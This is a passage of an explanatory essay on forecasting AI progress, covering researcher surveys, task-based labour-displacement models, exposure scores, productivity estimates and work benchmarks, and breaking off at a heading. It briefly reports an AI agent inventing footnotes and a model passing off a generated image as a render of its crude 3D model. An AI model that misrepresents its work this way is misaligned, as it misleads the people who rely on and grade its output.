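# Choosing models and metrics for forecasting AI progress: labour displacement and intelligence explosion

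## What do the two kinds of forecast predict, and where do they part?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) deal with two outcomes that people often confuse. *Labour displacement* is the loss of tasks, jobs or wages by human workers because AI does the work instead. An *intelligence explosion* is a very rapid rise in AI capabilities caused by AI systems improving AI. Either could happen without the other. A company could automate its own AI research while most offices carried on as before, and offices could replace workers with AI without AI research getting any faster. Forecasters therefore model the two separately, using different variables.

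### The AI Impacts surveys

Small changes in what forecasters are estimating can move a date by decades. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will outperform people at everything, and it words the question in two ways. Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will arrive, which is "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimate the date of "full automation of labor", when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that developers could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than the people who do it now. Both versions tell respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

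A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found a 69-year gap between forecasts for the two. In its autumn 2023 survey, the combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037. All 2,778 respondents had published at one of six leading AI venues, but 1,714 of them answered the question about tasks and a separate group of 774 answered the question about occupations. The gap is therefore between groups and doesn't show that any individual gave inconsistent answers.

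The same pattern appears in other years. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents to the 2016 survey put the 50% date for full automation 122 years away. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives that round's dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations.

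| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, and the gap between them has shrunk but is still very large. The newest figures come from AI Impacts' survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its respondents. The answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published.

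Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the task question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Fear of disruption could therefore push back the date for occupations, though respondents would have to be very pessimistic to add seven decades. The order of questions looks like a more promising explanation. Before respondents dated the full automation of occupations, they dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of a hard case will probably give a later date for all occupations. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

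Respondents may instead have ignored the instruction about feasibility and pictured machines actually replacing workers. The questionnaire made that easy. The 2022 version defined full automation by what machines could do, then asked how likely it was that full automation "will happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years (AI Impacts, 2022). Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording excludes deployment.

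The way the survey asks for and combines forecasts adds further uncertainty. In 2023, half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and half gave years for fixed probabilities. For HLMI, the 50% date was 34 years away in the fixed-years format but only 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight, and Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate. They also fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that these steps involve a number of judgement calls. A date such as 2116 depends especially heavily on those choices, because the furthest year in the fixed-years format was usually 50 years away, and anything later comes from the tail of the fitted curve.

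Experts give very different answers when the question shifts from what machines can do to whose jobs they can take. The surveys are better evidence of that difference than of how long businesses will take to adopt AI, so it would be a mistake to read the 69 years as a forecast of adoption.

### What counts as displacement

Labour displacement can mean several things. A bookkeeper might stop matching invoices but keep her job, or keep her job but earn less. The firm might also eliminate her position, after which she may or may not find other work. Economists also track *labour's share of income*, which is the share of an economy's income that goes to workers as pay. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital.

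In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) take a path for AI capabilities and work out separately what it implies for gross domestic product (GDP), the labour share, wages, unemployment and the movement of workers between occupations. In their most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP then grows by 15% a year, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. These scenarios illustrate a model and are not predictions, but the extreme one shows that output could boom while many workers fare badly. "AI will transform the economy" is therefore no use as a forecast, because it doesn't specify which variable will change.

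The survey gap depended on a further distinction. Work is *automatable* when AI could do it as well at equal cost, and *automated* when AI in fact does it. Automatable work becomes automated through *diffusion*, the economists' term for the spread of a technology from invention into ordinary use. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives rough odds for the length of the "diffusion gap", which it defines as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the moment when AI does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. The post estimates that personal computers took about twenty years to go from invaluable for most jobs to present in most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster. This is one writer's judgement, but it addresses diffusion, which the AI Impacts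 questions were not meant to capture.

### Four ideas inside "intelligence explosion"

Terminology is even less consistent on the research side. Many writers use the term "recursive self-improvement", but in a research note for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham complain that people mean incompatible things by it. Some mean any feedback from AI into AI development. Others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or AI that improves itself with no humans involved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the phrase as a technical term and defines four separate ideas instead.

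A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Engineers use computers to design better computers, so computing has had a feedback loop for decades, and arguably most technologies have too. A forecaster therefore learns very little from finding a feedback loop in AI development until someone measures its strength.

Research is *automatable* when AI alone can make technical improvements at least as good as human researchers would make at the same cost. Companies might still employ human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption of AI.

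*Self-sustaining acceleration* is progress in AI capabilities that speeds up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. The condition about inputs matters because AI companies have been rapidly adding staff and chips, so fast progress may simply reflect that spending.

An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit inside twenty-four months. Progress can also keep accelerating by itself without an explosion. If the nth doubling takes twelve months divided by n, the doublings take twelve months, six, four, three, and so on. Progress still speeds up forever, but the total time grows without limit, so capability is finite on every date. No real quantity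 becomes infinite, so the strict definition describes how an equation behaves until something outside it limits growth.

These ideas are easy to confuse. Machines could take over all the research and still make slower and slower progress, if each improvement were harder to find than the last or if some necessary input ran short. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues disagree that an explosion would be certain.

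The AI Impacts surveys follow everyday usage, which is looser than the strict definition. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty years. Those medians did not change between 2016 and 2023, even though the expected date of HLMI moved fourteen years earlier. Respondents' views on when machines will match people seem fairly separate from their views on what happens next.

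### Production functions, elasticity and diminishing returns

Both kinds of model use three ideas from economics. A *production function* gives the output for any set of inputs. For example, two bakers with one oven might make 200 loaves a day. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 10% more baking hours yield 5% more loaves, the elasticity of loaves to hours is 0.5. Formally, the elasticity of an output Y with respect to an input X is ∂ log Y / ∂ log X, and when Y equals X raised to a fixed power, the elasticity is that power. *Diminishing returns* set in when each extra unit of an input adds less output than the one before. If a second baker adds 80 loaves a day, a third sharing the same oven might add only 40.

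Research can have diminishing returns too, because people tend to find the easy ideas first. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which estimate that a 1% larger stock of technology speeds up further discovery by much less than 1% (an elasticity well below one). Keeping growth steady therefore takes ever more research effort. Models of an intelligence explosion are used mainly to work out whether AI can supply enough of that effort to reverse the pattern.

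### One chain with two branches

The two forecasts share the first part of a causal chain. Computing power and algorithms together produce an AI system's capability. Better algorithms raise *algorithmic efficiency*, which means a developer needs less computation to train a system to a given level of capability. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Capability then produces *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises its users' output.

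Displacement forecasts then predict how AI spreads through the wider economy. An insurer, for example, has to buy the system, connect it to its records, satisfy its regulator and get its claims staff to use it. Tasks move from people to machines only after these steps, and jobs, wages and output change after that. A delay at any step delays the effect on workers, however capable the system is.

People who disagree about AI's economic effects may disagree about any of these links. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. On capability, 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On uplift, 59% of the staff reported that AI cut a task to a quarter of its usual time or less, compared with 26% of the adults who use AI at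 work. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. But the relationship between expecting AI to do more of one's own job and expecting higher unemployment was very similar in both groups. Much of the disagreement between these two groups therefore seems to be about the early links in the chain. Anthropic's staff are not a neutral sample, though, and both groups could be wrong about unemployment.

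Forecasts of an intelligence explosion involve a shorter chain of events, which doesn't depend on other businesses adopting AI. A more capable system helps its developer's researchers write code and run experiments. They use the better algorithms they find to build a still more capable system, which helps with the next round of research. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, this loop can run even if capability has no effect on economic output. The research still needs people, chips and data, and a shortage of any of them could weaken the loop.

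The shorter path may also require different abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow capabilities*, which improve algorithms, from *broad capabilities*, which produce value across the economy. AI might become very good at making training code run faster, where a computer can check the result at once, and remain mediocre at work where success is hard to verify. Algorithms could then improve at an accelerating rate while most jobs changed little. They concede that this division is a strong simplification, since narrow gains would probably extend to much of coding and mathematics and might eventually spread further. Revenue can also link the two, because when AI earns more, its developers can buy more computing power, which raises capability again.

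## How is job displacement modelled?

Economists usually model labour displacement by breaking jobs into tasks. A bookkeeper matches invoices, chases late payments and explains the accounts to her boss, and software might automate one of these tasks long before the others. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version that most AI forecasts now use. In their model, an economy produces output by completing many tasks, and firms choose between people and machines for each one.

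### The task-based model

In general, a firm automates a task when a machine's cost per unit is lower than the wage divided by the worker's hourly output. Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $30 an hour and she checks six claims in that time, so each check costs $5. If software can check a claim equally well for $2, the insurer uses the software. Inspecting a flooded house might cost $60 with a human inspector and $200 with a robot, so the insurer keeps using a person. Firms automate more tasks as machines get better or cheaper, and return some tasks to workers if wages fall.

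When a machine takes over a task, people lose that work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But automation also lowers the insurer's costs, so it can cut its premiums, sell more policies and hire more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. This productivity effect creates work for people, and its size depends on how much the machine saves. Software that checks a claim for $4.90 displaces as many claims handlers as software that does it for $2, but it leaves almost no savings to pay for growth.

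Suppose an economy has 100 tasks that each receive the same share of spending, and people do 60 of them. Labour's share of income is then 60%. If machines take over six of those tasks, labour's share falls to 54%. Total pay is labour's share multiplied by output, so it falls unless output grows by more than 11%. Now suppose that new businesses create ten tasks that only people can do. People then do 64 of 110 tasks, and labour's share recovers to 58%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this recovery *reinstatement*. According to *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), they found that new tasks have historically replaced roughly as much work as automation took away.

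The example assumes that each task's share of spending stays fixed. If tasks are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution below one), spending shifts towards the tasks that machines have not made cheaper. That helps the people who still do those tasks.

In the model, automation can hurt or help workers, depending on how many tasks machines take, how much money they save and how quickly new tasks appear. Forecasters have focused mostly on estimating how many tasks AI could take.

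### Exposure scores

*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up. In the most famous early attempt to measure something similar, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne scored whole occupations. In 2013 they labelled the automation potential of a sample of US occupations, used machine learning to predict the rest, and concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk. Gupta and Kumar (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* that the high-risk share fell to between 9% and 14% across the OECD's mostly rich member countries when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the separate tasks inside each occupation. The estimate fell because most jobs that look automatable as a whole contain some tasks that aren't.

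*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) therefore scored tasks, using 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. They marked a task E1 if an LLM alone could do that, E2 if it would take extra software built around the LLM, and E0 otherwise.

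An occupation then gets three scores. The lowest, α, counts only its E1 tasks. The middle score, β, also counts each E2 task as half, and the highest, ζ, counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1 and four are E2, its α is 0.2, its β is 0.4 and its ζ is 0.6.

The share of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the choice of score. According to the human raters, 3% of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed to LLMs alone, but up to 49% did once the raters allowed for extra software and other generative models. The commonly quoted figure of 19% uses β. Most of the measured exposure in 2023 therefore came from the raters' judgements about software that developers could build.

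The labels are also less reliable than they look. Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4, an LLM, rate the tasks, and the two agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1. But each marked only about 15% of tasks as E1, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by labelling at random in those proportions. The correlation between their E1 labels was 0.22, compared with 0.59 for β and 0.65 for ζ. The two sets of ratings are more similar when averaged by occupation. The human raters knew LLMs well but mostly did not know the occupations.

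Newer scores try to keep up with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step work using tools such as a web browser. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) keeps the test of halving the time but applies it to the most capable LLMs of 2026 in agentic form. Gupta and Kumar attempt something more ambitious, a score for the risk that agents displace an occupation altogether. Their Agentic Task Exposure (ATE) score is

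ATE = sum over tasks of (importance × AI capability × workflow coverage × adoption).

*Workflow coverage* is the degree to which an agent could finish a task without handing it to a person for coordination or judgement. Gupta and Kumar cut coverage by 25%, to 0.75, when a task description contains words such as "negotiate". If AI capability on negotiating the terms of a sale is 0.8 and adoption is 0.9, the task scores 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.54. This counts towards the occupation's score in proportion to the task's importance.

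Gupta and Kumar calculate that by 2030, 93% of the 236 occupations they studied will score above 0.35, their threshold for moderate risk, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Judges, credit analysts and sustainability specialists are among the highest-scoring, at 0.43 to 0.47. California seems very unlikely to replace its judges with software by 2030, even if much of their work is reading and writing. The keyword rubric is supposed to lower scores for legally accountable work, but Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that it misses tasks whose descriptions lack the relevant keywords.

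The adoption figures are an even bigger problem. Gupta and Kumar assume an S-shaped curve that puts Bay Area adoption at about 60% in 2025 and 91% in 2030. They base this partly on a McKinsey survey in which 62% of enterprises were experimenting with agents, but a firm can try out an agent without handing its workflow over to it. The ATE score is useful for ranking occupations, but it is a poor guide to when they will decline.

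Other researchers start from what people already use AI for. Anthropic calculates an "observed exposure" score, which is higher when AI can feasibly do an occupation's tasks, people often use Claude for those tasks at work, and more of that use is automated. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses agent configurations that people share on GitHub. These scores don't depend on guesses about adoption, but each is based on the users of a single company or website.

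None of this is a forecast of job loss. Eloundou and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, and they give no dates for adoption. A task that takes half as long still takes a person some time. The economist Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the rest of the job may also limit the gain in output. A software developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings. If coding fills half her week, doubling her coding speed lets her finish the week's work in 75% of the time, so her output can rise by only a third.

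Gupta and Kumar argue persuasively that exposure scores could also understate the danger. Older scores treat an occupation as surviving while machines take over its tasks. But if agents can close a company's books at 80% of human quality, and one reviewer can catch the errors of fifty agents, the company has little reason to keep its bookkeepers for the remaining 20%. Whether this happens depends on costs as well as ability. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a report on a workshop of economists, concludes that the large fixed costs of AI drive firms' decisions about automation. A $500,000 system that saves $10,000 a year per clerk pays for itself in one year at a firm with fifty clerks, but takes ten years at a firm with five.

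### Two estimates from one formula

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first circulated in 2024) combines exposure, cost and savings to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. The result has become the standard low estimate of AI's economic effect. The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, by which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises TFP in proportion to that part's share of GDP. If claims checking makes up 1% of GDP and becomes 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%.

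The estimate multiplies four numbers. Tasks exposed to AI account for 19.9% of GDP, a figure based on the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Automation is profitable in 23% of them, which comes from a study of computer vision at current costs. The saving in labour costs is 27%, from two experiments with generative AI. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the total saving is smaller than the saving on labour. That gives

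0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007.

In this model, AI affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years and makes them about 15% cheaper, which raises TFP by 0.7% over the decade. That is 0.07 percentage points a year. People usually cite 0.06 points, which is slightly lower than these inputs give.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much.

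| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 0.199 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| TFP gain, percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

The largest source of disagreement between these economists is how they score exposure. If Aghion and Bunel had used Acemoglu's exposure figure and kept everything else, their estimate would have been 0.23 points. Their 60% comes from a study that scored the abilities a job needs instead of its tasks. That study doesn't report a share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share would be similar. The two task-based studies they cite both give a little under 20%. No one has tested either scoring method against later productivity growth.

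Estimates of the cost savings depend on which experiments they include. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of a 40% gain for people doing analysts' work and a 14% gain for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel use 25% for customer service, because the gain grew after the first month. They also include a study in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu left out because its task was too narrow. Both choices are defensible, but researchers tend to run such experiments on tasks where they expect AI to help, so Aghion and Bunel's average saving of 40% looks optimistic when applied to every exposed task that firms automate.

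With other inputs from the studies they reviewed, Aghion and Bunel get anything from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points. They also compared AI with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during Europe's wave of electrification in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computing boom around 2000. The "roughly 1% a year" that people often attribute to them comes from this comparison. It assumes that AI will affect productivity about as much as electricity or computers did, although the size of that effect is what a forecast is supposed to estimate.

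In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Tom Cunningham argues that both estimates "effectively assume that AI will not get any better" and merely extrapolate from existing systems. He has a point, because the forecast covers a decade, but the exposure scores behind Acemoglu's estimate describe LLMs of 2023 and the productivity experiments used tools of about the same age.

Aghion and Bunel can partly answer Cunningham. At current costs, automation would be profitable in 23% of exposed tasks. They raise this to 50% because they expect the cost of computing to fall by 22% a year. Without that change their estimate would be 0.31 points instead of 0.68, so falling costs account for more than half of it. But Cunningham's objection still partly applies, because in their calculation AI gets much cheaper over the decade but can't do any new tasks or save more time on the old ones. A defender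 of Acemoglu could add that the exposure scores already allow for new software, though not for better models to run it on.

Updating the inputs can change the estimate a lot. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's figure with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, which uses the same kind of accounting with data on how people use Claude. Anthropic sells Claude, so its estimate deserves some caution.

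Even if every task in the economy were exposed and profitable to automate, with a 40% saving in labour cost, the formula would give only 2.3 points a year. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable when AI transforms most of the economy. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their own estimate excludes one such effect, AI's help in producing new ideas.

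Few economists' forecasts allow AI capabilities to change, and Cunningham knew of only two concrete ones in late 2025. In one, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, GDP triples over fifteen years, while wages rise a little and then collapse once machines can do everything. A productivity estimate such as Acemoglu's therefore doesn't measure how many people will lose their jobs.

### Why demand matters

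When workers become more productive, their employer can make the same amount with fewer people, but it may also sell more if prices fall. The *demand elasticity*, η, is roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose that AI doubles the output of every translator, that translators' pay is the only cost of a translation and stays the same, and that competition forces prices down in step with costs. The price halves. Customers buy 2^η times as many translations as before, and each translation takes half as much labour. Employment therefore changes by a factor of

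2^η ÷ 2 = 2^(η−1).

Employment falls by 29% if η is 0.5 (a factor of 0.71), stays the same if η is 1, and rises by 41% if η is 1.5 (a factor of 1.41). Employment could therefore rise in one occupation and fall in another with the same exposure score and productivity gain, because their customers behave differently.

The optimistic case assumes that doubling translators' productivity halves the price of a translation. If their pay is only half the cost and other costs stay the same, the price falls by only a quarter. If the elasticity of demand, η, is 1.5, customers then buy 54% more translations and employment falls by 23%. η would have to be above 2.4 to prevent job losses. Firms might also keep some of the savings as profit, in which case the price would fall by even less.

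This assumes that each translation still needs a human translator. Once AI can do the whole job, firms can meet extra demand by using more AI instead of hiring more translators.

### Hiring frictions and sudden displacement

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a job market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. The simulation has 300 human job seekers and 25 firms. People take time to find openings, while each AI system without a job applies to five firms each period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. They dismiss a person when replacing them with an AI system would save enough in wages over twelve periods to cover the cost of firing.

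When an AI worker costs 70% of the human wage, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points. The rise again depends heavily on demand elasticity. It is 7.2 points when the elasticity is 1.5 and 0.3 points when it is 8. An elasticity of 1.5 increased employment in the translator example, where AI made human workers more productive. Here AI fills whole positions, so people get only some of the jobs that expansion creates.

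When AI costs the same as a person, unemployment rises by 9.2 points even though no firm dismisses anyone, since doing so would save nothing. When AI is cheap, firms expand from about 250 positions to 312, and people fill some of the new jobs. At equal cost, firms expand to only 277 positions, and AI applicants still fill many of the openings because they apply in every period, are never wrongly rejected at screening and accept any wage. Limiting each AI system to one application per period barely changes the result.

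The result depends on an unlimited supply of adequate AI applicants and on fixed wages. In a real market, people repeatedly passed over for AI might accept lower pay, in which case wages would fall and unemployment would rise less. Fofanah describes the parameters as stylised and does not present the results as estimates for any real economy. The simulation does show that firms can displace people without firing anyone.

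Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), who work at Google DeepMind, ask in *Organizing Intelligence* when AI would compete with entire firms. They separate *competence* (skill at tasks) from *coordination* (the ability to work well with others). In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer has the reverse. Output depends on both skills and is limited mainly by the weaker one, so either person alone has a competence of 1.8. Together they average 5 on each skill and have a competence of 5. An AI system that scored 4 on both skills would have a competence of 4, so it would beat either person alone but lose to the pair. This may help explain why AI can outscore most people on tests without transforming the economy.

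Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. In the example, output per worker peaks at a firm size of

1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1,

where c is the average coordination score. The human specialists score 0.75, so their best firm has six members. At 0.9 the best size is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. If AI agents crossed that threshold, one enormous firm of AI agents could undercut the human firms, whose workers would then lose their jobs at around the same time. When AI joins firms that also employ people, by contrast, displacement is gradual.

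For this to happen, firms must be able to run as many copies of an AI system as they like at a fixed computing cost, and new firms must be free to enter the market. AI agents must also become far better at working together. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because of problems such as losing context when one agent handed work to another. They treat whether the threshold will be crossed as an open empirical question and call their results scenarios, not forecasts.

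Chen models sudden displacement as a feedback loop between automation and consumer spending. Workers spend a larger share of their income than owners of capital do. If workers spend 80% of their income and owners spend 20%, a fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 50% cuts consumer spending from 56% of output to 50%. Firms that sell less come under pressure to cut costs, so they automate more, and spending falls again. Chen thinks AI could make this worse than earlier automation did, because the best-paid fifth of Americans account for roughly 59% of consumer spending and often do the kind of work that AI can do.

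New tasks counteract the spiral. Labour's share holds steady or rises if they appear fast enough, and settles at a lower level if they appear more slowly. In Chen's explosive case, AI improves so quickly that new tasks cannot offset the spiral, and labour's share falls to zero in finite time unless governments step in. This happens only if firms respond to weak sales by automating faster and the creation of new tasks becomes less and less responsive as AI improves.

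Chen's threshold for an explosion is not convincing. As printed, the stability condition in the paper's short proof implies that faster substitution by AI makes labour's share *more* stable, which is the opposite of Chen's conclusion. The spiral is still a coherent possibility, and Chen presents the work as a stress test, not a prediction. Chen also expects firms to stop creating jobs before they lay many people off. This would be harder to detect than layoffs, because unemployment claims don't include jobs that were never created.

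## What do measurements of displacement show?

Forecasters can look for labour displacement in several kinds of data, which Cunningham orders from tests of capability, through uplift, adoption and use, to changes in hiring and wages. The early measures give the most warning but are the weakest evidence about jobs, and by late 2026 they had changed much more than the later ones.

### Tests on real work

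Researchers can give an AI system the same assignments as paid professionals on the day it comes out, so results from these tests change before other measures of displacement. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from 1,320 assignments in 44 occupations. OpenAI chose occupations that have large wage bills in nine major sectors of the US economy and in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the assignments from their own work. Each includes a request, often reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. The average assignment takes an expert seven hours.

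To score a model, experts in the same occupation compare its work with a professional's without knowing which is which. They do this for 220 of the assignments, and each comparison takes over an hour. At launch, graders judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the professional or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts within months, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50% if there were any ties. If graders called 10% of comparisons a tie, it would score 55%.

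*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 240 finished projects, mostly by freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. They include animations, product designs, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. At launch in October 2025, the best AI agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Its successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. On average, they were worth less than half as much as projects in the whole set, though some very expensive projects raise the overall average.

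GPT-5.2 also scored 2.5% on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, even though it had matched the experts on GDPval. The two results are consistent because the tests measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. RLI uses whole projects, many of which involve video, 3D models or interactive graphics. Agents often failed these projects because they couldn't check their own work; one delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

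The automation rate has since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. That is about six times the best score at launch and nearly twice the 8.3% of Opus 4.8. Newer models have come out, so the best rate today is probably higher.

Some of the improvement came from a more generous set-up. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on each project. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and take up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised its drafts. Work counts as automatable only if AI can do it at equal cost, and an agent that used its whole budget would cost only $50 less than a freelancer paid the median price of $200.

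The choice of projects also affects the rate, in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring, project management and other work that involves clients or teams, which agents would probably find harder. They also left out back-end programming, which agents would probably find easier, because evaluators can't easily judge it on a web-based platform.

Human grading is slow and expensive, but AI graders aren't yet good enough to replace it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge would have to open its crude 3D model to notice that the picture came from an image generator instead.

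Forecasters also cannot simply reuse the trend in *time horizons*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. That measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The assumption holds fairly well in software, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on freelance projects did not fall as the projects got longer. Current models can do hours' worth of human coding or digital art in minutes and still fail to transcribe a piece of music.

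### Why finishing a task is not doing a job

Even a perfect score on these tests would not mean that AI could do the jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*). In GDPval, somebody has already worked out what needs doing and put all the necessary context into the request. A real client might send an accountant half the receipts and forget to mention a second business. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had less context.

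Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, ran a less formal test in early 2026, giving AI agents three tasks from his own workplace. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent tried to move a finished article into a newsletter and made up the footnotes. Moving the article takes a person about two hours, while building the website would take several days, so the time a person needs for a task was again a poor guide to how hard it was for AI.

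Ho gave AI a 50% chance of managing the website on its first try by late 2027, the newsletter by mid-2028 and the article by around the start of 2029. These forecasts are one person's judgement, made after he spent up to an hour on each task using models that are now out of date. He also chose tasks that he expected to be fairly hard.

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three. If Claude became better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, the staff would still have to follow the guest's answers and think of good follow-up questions during the recording. He argues that people who reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will do it will forecast automation too early, because they often don't notice the next bottleneck until they reach it.

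He is less convincing about why tests such as GDPval miss this. He blames the need for automatic grading, but GDPval's main scores come from human experts. Its bigger weakness as a test of whole jobs is that each assignment is self-contained.

### Adoption and use

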